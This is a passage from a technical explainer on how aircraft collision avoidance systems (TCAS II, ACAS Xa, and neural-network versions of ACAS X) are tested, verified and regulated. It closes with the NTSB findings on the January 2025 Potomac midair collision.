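Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, were the first to test TCAS with the new model. They ran 500,000 encounters with different combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour. Without TCAS, about 0.31% ended in an NMAC. With version 7.1 on both aircraft and both crews responding, the risk ratio was 1.59%, made up of 1.28% unresolved risk and 0.31% induced risk. When one crew ignored its advisory, the ratio rose to 9.61%, nearly half of it induced. Against an intruder without TCAS, it was 12.29%. The factors of about 62 and 8 given earlier for TCAS correspond to the version 7.0 results of 1.61% and 12.46%.

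If the 500,000 encounters had been drawn directly from the model, only about 500,000 × 0.0031 × 0.0159 ≈ 25 would have ended in an NMAC with both crews responding. A count of n rare events typically has a relative error of about 1 ÷ √n from chance, which is 20% here. That is far too large to distinguish 1.59% from 1.61%, even though running the same encounters through both versions removes some of the error.

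The researchers used importance sampling instead. They deliberately generated too many close encounters and gave each a smaller weight to compensate:

P(NMAC) ≈ (1 ÷ N) × Σ hit<sub>i</sub> × p(x<sub>i</sub>) ÷ q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Here N is the number of encounters, and hit<sub>i</sub> is 1 if encounter i ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The miss distances in that encounter are x<sub>i</sub>, p is their probability density in the encounter model, and q is their density in the distribution the researchers sampled from.

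The researchers chose the sampling distribution q so that 95% of pairs would pass within 500 feet horizontally and 47.5% within 100 feet vertically. About 45% of the samples would therefore have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if neither aircraft had manoeuvred, compared with 0.3% in the model. On average, each of those samples counts as 0.003 ÷ 0.45, or about 1/150 of an encounter. The researchers also needed the samples with wider miss distances, because an advisory can turn a safe pass into an NMAC.

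The weights correct for the difference between q and the encounter model, but not for any difference between the encounter model and real traffic. Choosing q is also difficult, because a distribution that rarely samples the dangerous cases gives a poor estimate. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which improves the sampling distribution over several rounds of simulation.

The saving matters more for rarer events. To estimate a probability of one in a billion to within about 10%, plain sampling needs roughly 100 failures, since 1 ÷ √100 = 10%. At one failure per billion runs, that takes about 100 billion simulated runs.

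### ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II

Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 on several sets of encounters. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce the results that the FAA presented to RTCA, the American body that develops standards for aviation equipment:

| Measure | Encounter set | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
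| NMACs per million encounters | LLCEM (6.0 million encounters) | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| NMACs per million encounters | SAVAL (75.2 million) | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| NMACs per million encounters | SA01 (100,000) | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | TRAMS (293,101) | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Alerts when both aircraft are level and 500 feet apart vertically | TRAMS (175,184) | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
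| Encounters in which the aircraft cross in altitude | TRAMS (293,101) | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversed advisories | TRAMS (293,101) | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

LLCEM is the encounter set drawn from the nine-month radar model. Katz and colleagues note that such sets are generally accepted as standards for measuring collision avoidance systems. SA01 is the engineers' name for the reversal weakness in TCAS II that contributed to the Überlingen collision. ACAS Xa improved most on the SA01 encounters, the kind in which TCAS II had done worst.

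The 20% improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If the LLCEM encounters were simple random samples, TCAS II had about 1,300 NMACs and ACAS Xa about 1,040, each with a sampling error of about 3%. Importance sampling would normally make the error smaller. Any serious error in these figures is therefore more likely to come from the encounter model than from the number of simulated encounters.

The alert figures need more caution, because the true reduction in alerts may be smaller than 52%. The encounters come from TRAMS, an FAA monitoring programme that adds receivers to radars in busy areas to pick up the message a TCAS unit sends when it issues a resolution advisory. Espindle and colleagues report that the processing software saves the tracks around each of these advisories. The comparison therefore starts from encounters in which TCAS II had alerted, and would mostly miss those in which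 only ACAS Xa would alert.

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight test campaigns during development. Katz and colleagues report that the team used the data to correct the simulation tools, find performance problems and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. The pilots kept a safe distance throughout, so the tests could not measure collision risk. Even if the encounters had been a random sample of dangerous ones, 279 without an NMAC would show with 95% confidence only that the NMAC rate was below about 3 ÷ 279, or 1.1%. Flight tests would need about 17,200 encounters without an NMAC to confirm the simulated rate in the LLCEM set, 0.017%.

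The nine-month operational evaluation used airline pilots on unscripted flights to find out whether the alerts were acceptable in normal work, but it could not measure collision risk. An airliner that flies eight hours a day for nine months flies about 2,200 hours, and would receive about two resolution advisories at the rate for short-haul aircraft under TCAS II. Across several aircraft, that is enough to show that some alerts are badly timed, and the evaluation did lead to changes.

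Engineers also used the simulations to tune the logic over 15 months. A system tuned this way may perform better on the encounter sets its designers used than on other traffic. As one safeguard, other organisations often carry out their own evaluations, which the standards committees discuss before they approve a system.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

An average risk gives little information about how the remaining failures happen. As part of the ACAS X validation team, Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely way a system can fail. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing the system.

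The search program does not look inside the simulator. It controls only the random seed, which determines what each simulated pilot does in the next second, with probabilities taken from the encounter model. The program scores each encounter as follows:

- It adds a reward if the encounter ends in an NMAC.
- If not, it subtracts the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- At every step, it adds the logarithm of the probability of what just happened.

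Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in an NMAC, the most likely one scores highest. Suppose one path needs a sudden dive with a probability of one in a million, and another needs two unusual turns, each with a probability of one in a hundred. The logarithms add up to about −13.8 for the first path and −9.2 for the second, so the second scores higher. A method called Monte Carlo tree search spends more runs on the opening moves that have led to high scores.

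The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a path to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of them. This 18% is not a failure rate, because the program was steering the pilots towards an NMAC. In a separate comparison with limited computing time, the tree search found more NMACs the longer it ran, while plain simulation found none.

In one typical failure, the system told the pilot to climb while above the intruder, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot began climbing from below the intruder, and a later reversal came too late. In other cases, the pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards one it was about to pass. Earlier alerts could reduce the last risk, but crews would also get more alerts in encounters that would end safely. Lee and colleagues considered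 these manoeuvres very rare in practice.

The team also searched 100 encounters with three aircraft and found NMACs in 25. Some of these NMACs exposed a flaw in coordination. ACAS X coordinates climbs and descents between only two aircraft at a time, so an aircraft with two intruders can receive contradictory messages. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others go around it. In these cases, all three received contradictory messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

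A second version of the search ran ACAS Xa and TCAS II side by side and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 paths, from 10 of the situations, in which ACAS Xa had an NMAC and TCAS II did not. The reverse search found 39 paths, from 22 situations, in which only TCAS II had an NMAC. In one encounter that only TCAS II resolved, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 4,800 feet a minute. TCAS II alerted earlier than ACAS Xa, which tends to wait before alerting. Waiting reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

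These searches cannot rule out other failures. The simulator also had noise-free sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so the searches could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by crews who ignore advisories. Tracking errors could still occur because both systems estimated the intruder's motion from altitudes rounded to 25 feet. Lee and colleagues thought such errors may have contributed to some of the TCAS II failures.

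### How far a risk ratio can support a safety claim

Critics of reliability claims for safety-critical software argue that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the very low failure rates such systems need. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing, and that models which extrapolate from the faults already found and corrected do not solve the problem. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

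Showing with 95% confidence that collisions happen no more than once per 650 million flight hours takes 1.95 billion hours without a collision. By the same calculation, showing a failure rate of no more than one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 40 years of the world's jet flying. Simulation can replace the flying, but then the result is only as accurate as the encounter model.

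Defenders of the ACAS X figures can reply that nobody needs to show such a low rate for this system alone. Controllers and procedures already prevent most dangerous encounters, and the risk ratio measures only the effect of collision avoidance on the remaining NMACs. Suppose 0.3% of encounters would end in an NMAC without the system and the risk ratio is 10%. Estimating the remaining risk to within 10% by plain sampling then takes 100 ÷ (0.003 × 0.1), or about 330,000 encounters, instead of 100 billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Quantification is more likely to be feasible for this modest claim than for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

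The reply deals with the number of samples but leaves the problem of the encounter model. Espindle and colleagues compared their results for TCAS II version 7.0 with earlier results from the European model:

| Situation | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews respond | 1.61% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores its advisory | 9.85% | 23.1% |
| Intruder has no TCAS | 12.46% | 23.1% |

The software was the same, yet in two of the three situations its estimated risk ratio was about twice as high under the European model. The researchers point out that 60% to 75% of aircraft in the US model fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one, and that TCAS has more trouble with an intruder that is climbing or descending. In the US model, the risk ratio against intruders without TCAS was 10.81% if the intruder was level and 16.10% if it was not. But if 45% of intruders were level,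 as in the middle of the European range, those figures would give:

0.45 × 10.81% + 0.55 × 16.10% ≈ 13.7%

That is still far below 23.1%, so most of the gap must come from other differences. For example, the European data included more traffic near airports, and the researchers processed their data differently and built a different kind of model. A risk ratio for ACAS Xa presumably also depends on the choice of model.

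Comparisons between two systems are more reliable, because both face the same encounters. When one crew ignored its advisory, version 7.1 of TCAS II did better than version 7.0 under both models, though by different amounts (from 9.85% to 9.61% in the US model and from 23.1% to 20.2% in the European one). ACAS Xa had fewer NMACs than TCAS II in all three sets. This is good evidence that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS II in encounters between two aircraft like the recorded ones, but weaker evidence that the improvement is 20%.

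A risk ratio also doesn't measure how often encounters happen. There was one every 61 flight hours in the US data and one every 430 in the European data. With version 7.0 on both aircraft and one crew ignoring its advisory, the US model gives about 5 NMACs per million flight hours and the European model about 1.5, even though American airspace has the better risk ratio.

The evidence covers only the recorded conditions. The radar model has no encounters below 1,000 feet, where TCAS II gives no resolution advisories and where the Washington collision of January 2025 happened. It also contains few, if any, drones, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warned against applying it to unmanned aircraft without adjustment.

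Recorded advisories provide a partial check on the model. Among 10,702 tracks of aircraft involved in real TCAS advisories, Espindle and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of those below 18,000 feet were level, close to the model's figure. Checking the simulation in detail is harder. When the researchers replayed encounters recorded near Boston, they could reproduce only about a quarter of the observed sequences of advisories. Radar reports a position about every 4.6 seconds, and small errors in a track can change which advisory the software gives or when.

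Monitoring can also confirm weaknesses that modelling has predicted. European analysts found the SA01 reversal problem by modelling in early 2000, more than two years before the Überlingen collision. Monitoring detected further cases from 2001 to 2005, and safety studies could then test the correction in simulation on many more such encounters than anyone had recorded.

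## Replacing the ACAS X table with a neural network

The size of the ACAS X logic table hardly matters on the ordinary computers that ran the test simulations, but it can decide whether the system fits on board an aircraft. The early tables of climb and descent advisories took up a few hundred megabytes. The drones' table of turns, with its seven variables, is far larger. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output of the optimisation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the turn table exceeds 2 gigabytes, and an aircraft would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory to run it. The latest versions of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 megabytes.

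In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and their colleagues proposed storing the table in neural networks. A neural network is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly compares the formula's output with entries in the table and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The aircraft then carries the weights and calculates each cost as needed.

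### How a network reproduces the table

The networks for ACAS X mostly consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the toy table described earlier, the cost of not alerting with one step left was 0.5 at a relative altitude of 0, 0.25 at 1 or −1, and zero beyond that. Three ReLUs reproduce all these costs exactly:

cost = ReLU(0.5 − 0.25 × ReLU(h) − 0.25 × ReLU(−h))

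Here h is the relative altitude. At h = 1, the two inner units output 1 and 0, so the cost is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The formula stays the same length no matter how many altitudes the table covers.

Approximating the real table takes a much longer formula. Julian and colleagues trained 45 networks for the drone version, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, one per advisory. That makes 13,305 numbers per network and about 600,000 in all, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

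A network can approximate the costs very accurately and still give the wrong advice. Suppose the table's cost is 0.010 for "turn left" and 0.012 for "turn right", so "turn left" is the best advisory. A network that outputs 0.0115 and 0.0110 is off by at most 0.0015, but it picks "turn right". If it output 0.020 and 0.022 instead, its errors would be much larger, but it would correctly pick "turn left". Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained with an asymmetric measure of error, which pushes the network to get both the costs and the best advisory right.

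Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. They had looked for states in which the networks represented the table poorly and changed the training to improve accuracy there. Splitting the table among many small networks also made the calculation about as fast as a table lookup. But a simulation covers only some of the possible states, and a network can make errors in the others.

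### Proving properties of a single answer

Researchers can sometimes prove what a ReLU network will do across a whole range of inputs. For example, we can show that the toy formula never gives a cost above 0.25 when h is between 1 and 3. Over that range, ReLU(h) equals h and ReLU(−h) is zero, so the cost is either 0.5 − 0.25h or zero. Neither can exceed 0.25 because h is at least 1. This holds for every value in the range, including those between grid points.

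Reluplex, a tool that Julian, Kochenderfer and three other researchers published in 2017, searches systematically for an input that makes a network violate a required property. If it finds none, none exists. The method works because each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is a linear formula once we know which are on. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>300</sup> on-off patterns, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, so a program can't try them all. Reluplex's developers applied it to early ACAS Xu networks to check ten properties, one of which required a turn whenever an intruder was directly ahead and approaching. In the worst case, though, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so Reluplex is practical only for small networks and limited ranges of inputs.

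Proofs like these need a definition of safe advice. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses the definition from Jeannin and colleagues' work on the ACAS X table. Under it, an advisory is unsafe if no later advisory could guarantee preventing an NMAC, even though a different choice at that moment would have left a way to prevent it.

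Researchers tested nine six-layer networks on VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xa. Reluplex can handle only straight-line boundaries, so they replaced the curved edges of the unsafe regions with straight segments and cut the regions into 42,032 slices. Reluplex searched all the slices in 11 hours and found unsafe advice in 3,957 of them (9.4%).

That percentage counts slices with at least one unsafe point, so it does not measure how often the system would give bad advice in flight. Some of the cases may be harmless, because the researchers drew the unsafe regions slightly too large to avoid missing any and assumed the worst about how long the aircraft would stay close horizontally. The pattern is still worrying because the most common fault was a failure to alert. After a period without an advisory, the unsafe cases clustered about seven seconds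 before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation, when there is little time to correct a mistake.

The search compared the networks with the safe regions, not with the table, so it could not show whether compression had caused a given fault. The table itself tended to advise nothing when an NMAC was unavoidable, because an alert would add a penalty without reducing the risk. The researchers overrode this by using the advice for six seconds ahead whenever less than six seconds remained.

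### Following the network through an encounter

Safety depends on the whole sequence of advisories, because each one changes the aircraft's path and so changes the input to the next. A proof about a single advisory therefore does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. For example, a network that ordered a left turn one second and a right turn the next would always satisfy the requirement to turn away from an approaching intruder, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on.

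*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies reachability analysis to the full loop of network advisories and aircraft motion. The analysis starts with a set of states, finds every advisory the network could give in them, calculates every state the aircraft could be in a moment later, and repeats the process from those new states. If none of the states it reaches is a near midair collision (NMAC), the system is safe under the analysis's assumptions. The method verified the safety of VerticalCAS and of HorizontalCAS, a similar system for turns.

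Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, reached the opposite result for the 45 original networks. They started from every state in which the aircraft were within 500 feet horizontally and had no vertical separation, then worked backwards in one-second steps to find the states that could have led there under the networks' advice. If the steps led back to a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the system had failed in an encounter it had handled from the start.

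Bak and Tran first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid to limit the number of cases, and made the grid finer whenever they could not prove the rounded system safe. They eventually found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision. This happened even though they assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an ownship that followed each advisory exactly and immediately. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions cannot be safe over its full range of speeds.

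The two results are compatible because they concern different networks and different speeds. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. Bak and Tran let the ownship fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. They also proved the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the ownship's speed. A proof for one pair of speeds does not cover other speeds, and a drone's collision avoidance system will meet many kinds of intruders.

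### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) instead accepted the networks' errors and stored a correction for each one. Their "Safety Net" combines the networks with a short table of the grid points where a network's advice differs from the original table's. In flight, the computer would round the aircraft's state to the nearest grid point and look for it in the short table. It would use the stored advisory if the point is there and run the network otherwise.

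The researchers built Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The horizontal system has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. The vertical system has nine, one for each previous advisory. They trained every network on all its grid points and tested it on the same points. This is acceptable here because the list of inputs is finite and the aim is to memorise it. Normally it would be a serious error, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

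They compared 120 network designs, with three kinds of unit, four depths, five widths and two forms of training target, and trained each five times. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units gave the fewest errors for their size. Changing the training target made a large difference. When they trained small vertical networks only to pick out the best advisory, instead of reproducing every cost, the typical share of errors fell by a factor of ten or more. The final results were:

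| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Grid points wrong without corrections | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

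Training took about 77 hours for the horizontal networks and 269 hours for the vertical ones. On a desktop processor, the horizontal system takes about 20 microseconds to produce an advisory and the vertical one about 46. ACAS X updates its advice once a second, so even a much slower aircraft computer should be fast enough.

### What the percentages hide

On average, the horizontal networks are wrong at 0.35% of 2.15 million grid points, or about 7,500, and the vertical networks at 2.23% of 36.5 million, or about 814,000. The system gives an advisory every second, so if the errors occurred at random, a vertical encounter lasting 40 seconds would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.9777<sup>40</sup>) of at least one wrong advisory.

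The errors aren't randomly distributed, and average accuracy doesn't show where they are. Networks tend to make mistakes where two advisories have nearly the same cost, and those mistakes may do little harm. But an average would count the missed alerts that Julian and colleagues found in the last seconds the same as a wrong answer about an intruder ten miles away.

An average over several networks can also hide a bad one. Christensen and colleagues report that a typical vertical network in their design study had an error rate 10 to 100 times lower than a typical horizontal one. Yet the final vertical networks have a worse average than the horizontal ones. One or two poor networks could explain this. If eight of the nine were perfect and the ninth was wrong at 20% of its points, the average agreement would still be 97.8%.

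The stored corrections remove all of these errors at the grid points. The Safety Net's main advantage over a network alone is that a poor network makes it larger but no less accurate.

The saving in memory is less clear. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets with the 4-gigabyte table, but that table belongs to a much larger system. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are small enough to store directly. A list with one byte per grid point, enough to record the best advisory, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list. The horizontal networks are larger than the list even without their corrections.

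The approach could still be useful for the full ACAS X, where a plain list would be enormous, but the memory it would need is unknown. Covering the full range of altitudes and climb rates in the ACAS Xa standard would take about 130 million grid points per vertical network instead of 4 million. With nine networks and the same error rate, the Safety Net would have to store about 26 million corrections, taking up about 7 gigabytes in the present format or 440 megabytes in the compact one, which is most of the memory in the GE computer. The horizontal system would grow far more, from 53,792 points per network to about 1.2 billion. Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to estimate the size of a certified system.

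Storing only the best advisory also discards the costs of the other advisories, which ACAS X needs to allow for uncertain tracking, several intruders and the ground. Christensen and colleagues point out that dropping the costs changes nothing at the grid points, which is true if the aircraft's state is known exactly and there is one intruder. Their comparison of training targets suggests that networks that also reproduced the costs would probably make many more errors.

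### Between the grid points

The guarantee applies only at grid points, and real aircraft are almost never exactly at one. The original system interpolates between neighbouring points, while the Safety Net rounds to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 21,000 feet, this moves the intruder about 1,650 feet sideways, more than three times the 500-foot limit for an NMAC. On the vertical grid, climb rates above 3,600 feet a minute are spaced 600 feet a minute apart, so rounding can change a rate by up to 300 feet a minute. Over 40 seconds, that changes the altitude by 200 feet.

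These errors need not accumulate, because the system rounds again every second and can correct its advice as the aircraft get closer. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) cites earlier simulations in which using the nearest grid point gave effective advice. The paper also proposes rounding to make verification easy, since a program can then run the network on every possible rounded input and check the answers. But this only verifies that the network matches a rounded version of the table, and somebody still has to show that rounding is safe.

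A proof can also cover the states between grid points. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues did this in 2021 for the first Safety Net, as Christensen and colleagues describe. They divided the horizontal states into boxes with grid points at the corners. For each box, a verification program tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, they stored the table's entries for that box. The agreement therefore holds for every state in every box.

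This took far more computation per state than running a network once. A fast approximate method handled most boxes, and the team used slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, for the rest. They also limited the problem to 304,000 boxes, for aircraft with no vertical separation and a single pair of speeds (438 and 414 feet per second). A full-range horizontal grid with 1.2 billion points would have roughly 4,000 times as many boxes, and the team would have to repeat the work for each time value and previous advisory. Rounding takes little enough computation to cover all the time values in HorizontalCAS, but it leaves the states between the grid points unproved.

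Even a proof for every continuous state would show only that the network agrees with the table. It would rule out solution error added by compression, but not the solution error already in the table. A network that exactly matched the 2015 table that Jeannin and colleagues checked would repeat every counterexample they found. Model error would also remain, so if pilots responded less often than the designers assumed, the network would do no better than the table.

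### What regulators ask of learned components

Aviation authorities normally require a software designer to break the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and then for each part of the code, and to show that every line serves one of them. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains that this method doesn't work for machine learning, because nobody can trace an individual weight in a network to a requirement. The FAA expects its existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function and not create unacceptable hazards, to be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training. Its guidance on how to show that software meets those regulations is not adequate, and it plans to develop new methods.

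The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. Authorities can assess each version of a learned system before it flies. The FAA treats learning systems as a matter for research. It wants to gain experience with low-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft, before it considers critical functions on airliners. The roadmap gives ACAS X as an existing example of machine learning, although the system's designers computed its table from a model they had written instead of fitting it to data.

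A neural network that compresses the ACAS X table is unusually easy to check for a learned system, because engineers can treat the table as the requirement and compare the network with it point by point. For a network that recognises runways in camera images, there is no list of the correct answers for every possible image. Engineers still need the simulations and proofs described earlier to judge whether the table itself is good enough.

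The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI, came out in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them, acting automatically under human oversight. EASA adds steps for the training data, the training process and the trained model to the usual sequence of design and testing. Among other things, a developer has to:

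- put a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data
- verify the trained network against its requirements
- show that it is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed for, including rare and extreme cases
- verify it again once it is running on the aircraft's own hardware and software.

Statistical theory gives limits on a network's error for new inputs, but for large networks these are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets EASA's objective on this exactly, because every allowed input is on the grid and every error on the grid has a correction. This is their own reading of EASA's objectives, and it depends on whether rounded conditions are an acceptable substitute for continuous ones. The aircraft's other systems must handle intruders outside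 the grid.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to Level 3 systems, which may run with no person present. A collision avoidance network that advises a pilot would probably belong in Level 1, while a drone that avoids other aircraft by itself would be closer to Level 3. The proposal splits the objective on new inputs into a limit calculated before training and a limit checked afterwards. Christensen and colleagues say that a Safety Net satisfies the check, but that the advance calculation is still limited by the weakness of the statistical theory.

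The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is writing formal rules separately. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA wrote that the use of AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that the amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to be for alerts about running off the end of a runway, followed by traffic detection.

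Manufacturers would normally follow an industry standard to satisfy either authority. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation equipment standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026.

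The first version of the standard would cover only networks that engineers train on examples with known answers and freeze before use. A network trained to reproduce the ACAS X table meets that condition. But the standard would stop at assurance level C, the third of five levels of rigour, which corresponds to failures with "major" effects, so developers could not use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory from ACAS X could be catastrophic. If a safety assessment agreed, the standard would not cover a network that issued ACAS X advisories, however closely it matched the table.

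## The Washington collision of January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet carried TCAS II, which warned its pilots of traffic 19 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb, because it does not issue such instructions close to the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

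### A helicopter route beneath a landing path

The jet was a CRJ700 arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. PSA Airlines flew it for American Airlines under the American Eagle name. The helicopter was a Black Hawk with a crew of three, returning to base along Helicopter Routes 1 and 4, which followed the river past the airport. One of its pilots was taking an annual flying test with night vision goggles.

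Beside the airport, Route 4 ran along the east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Jets landing on runway 33 crossed the river there. The helicopter chart did not show their approach path, and the airlines' charts did not show the helicopter routes. FAA staff testified that they had not designed the routes to separate helicopters from airliners, but most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed believed that staying at or below the published altitude kept them clear.

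The NTSB had already calculated, in urgent recommendations issued in March 2025, that a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the correct path to runway 33, and closer if the helicopter flew further out over the river. Both crews could therefore follow their charts exactly and still be within the 100-foot vertical limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

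The aircraft collided at 278 feet, well above the helicopter's maximum permitted altitude, though the helicopter's crew may not have known they were too high. A barometric altimeter calculates altitude from air pressure. The air that a helicopter's rotor pushes down raises the pressure at the sensors, so the altimeter reads low. The helicopter's recorded barometric altitude was about 100 feet below its true altitude. The Army estimated that instrument error could account for 20 to 45 feet on this type of helicopter, and airflow for another 50 feet if it had external fuel tank supports, as this one did. Together these total 70 to 95 feet, about the size of the whole planned gap. Both errors were within permitted limits. The Army's flying standard also allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude.

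### The last two minutes

Nearly five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for departures, and they agreed. The controller was handling airliners and helicopters on separate radio frequencies, so both crews could hear the controller but not each other.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about a CRJ at 1,200 feet, just south of the Wilson Bridge and circling to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves. |
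| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter's crew whether they have the CRJ in sight. |
| 19 | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in the jet. The aircraft are about 1 nautical mile apart. |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ. One of the helicopter's pilots presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks most of the instruction. |
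| 15 | The instructor again reports the aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves it. |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up. |

Under visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft becomes responsible for staying clear of it. FAA guidance sets no minimum distance for this, so the usual separation minimum no longer applied. When the instructor first reported the jet in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of five airliners approaching in the dark. Through night vision goggles, each would have looked like a point of light. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. It also concluded that the crew did not expect the jet to cross their path because they had not heard that it was circling to another runway.

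The tower's conflict alert also worked, but it gave the controller little help in judging the danger because it sounds the same and flashes the same two letters for every conflict, however severe. It was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and controllers at the tower told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths. The controller responded by questioning the helicopter's crew and never warned the jet's crew. According to the NTSB, safety alerts to both crews could have led them to avoid the collision.

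The jet's pilots had little chance of seeing the helicopter. It was in front of them for most of the last three minutes, but it looked tiny and was hard to distinguish from the city lights. In the NTSB's reconstruction, it appeared against the dark river only about ten seconds before the collision.

### Why TCAS gave no instruction

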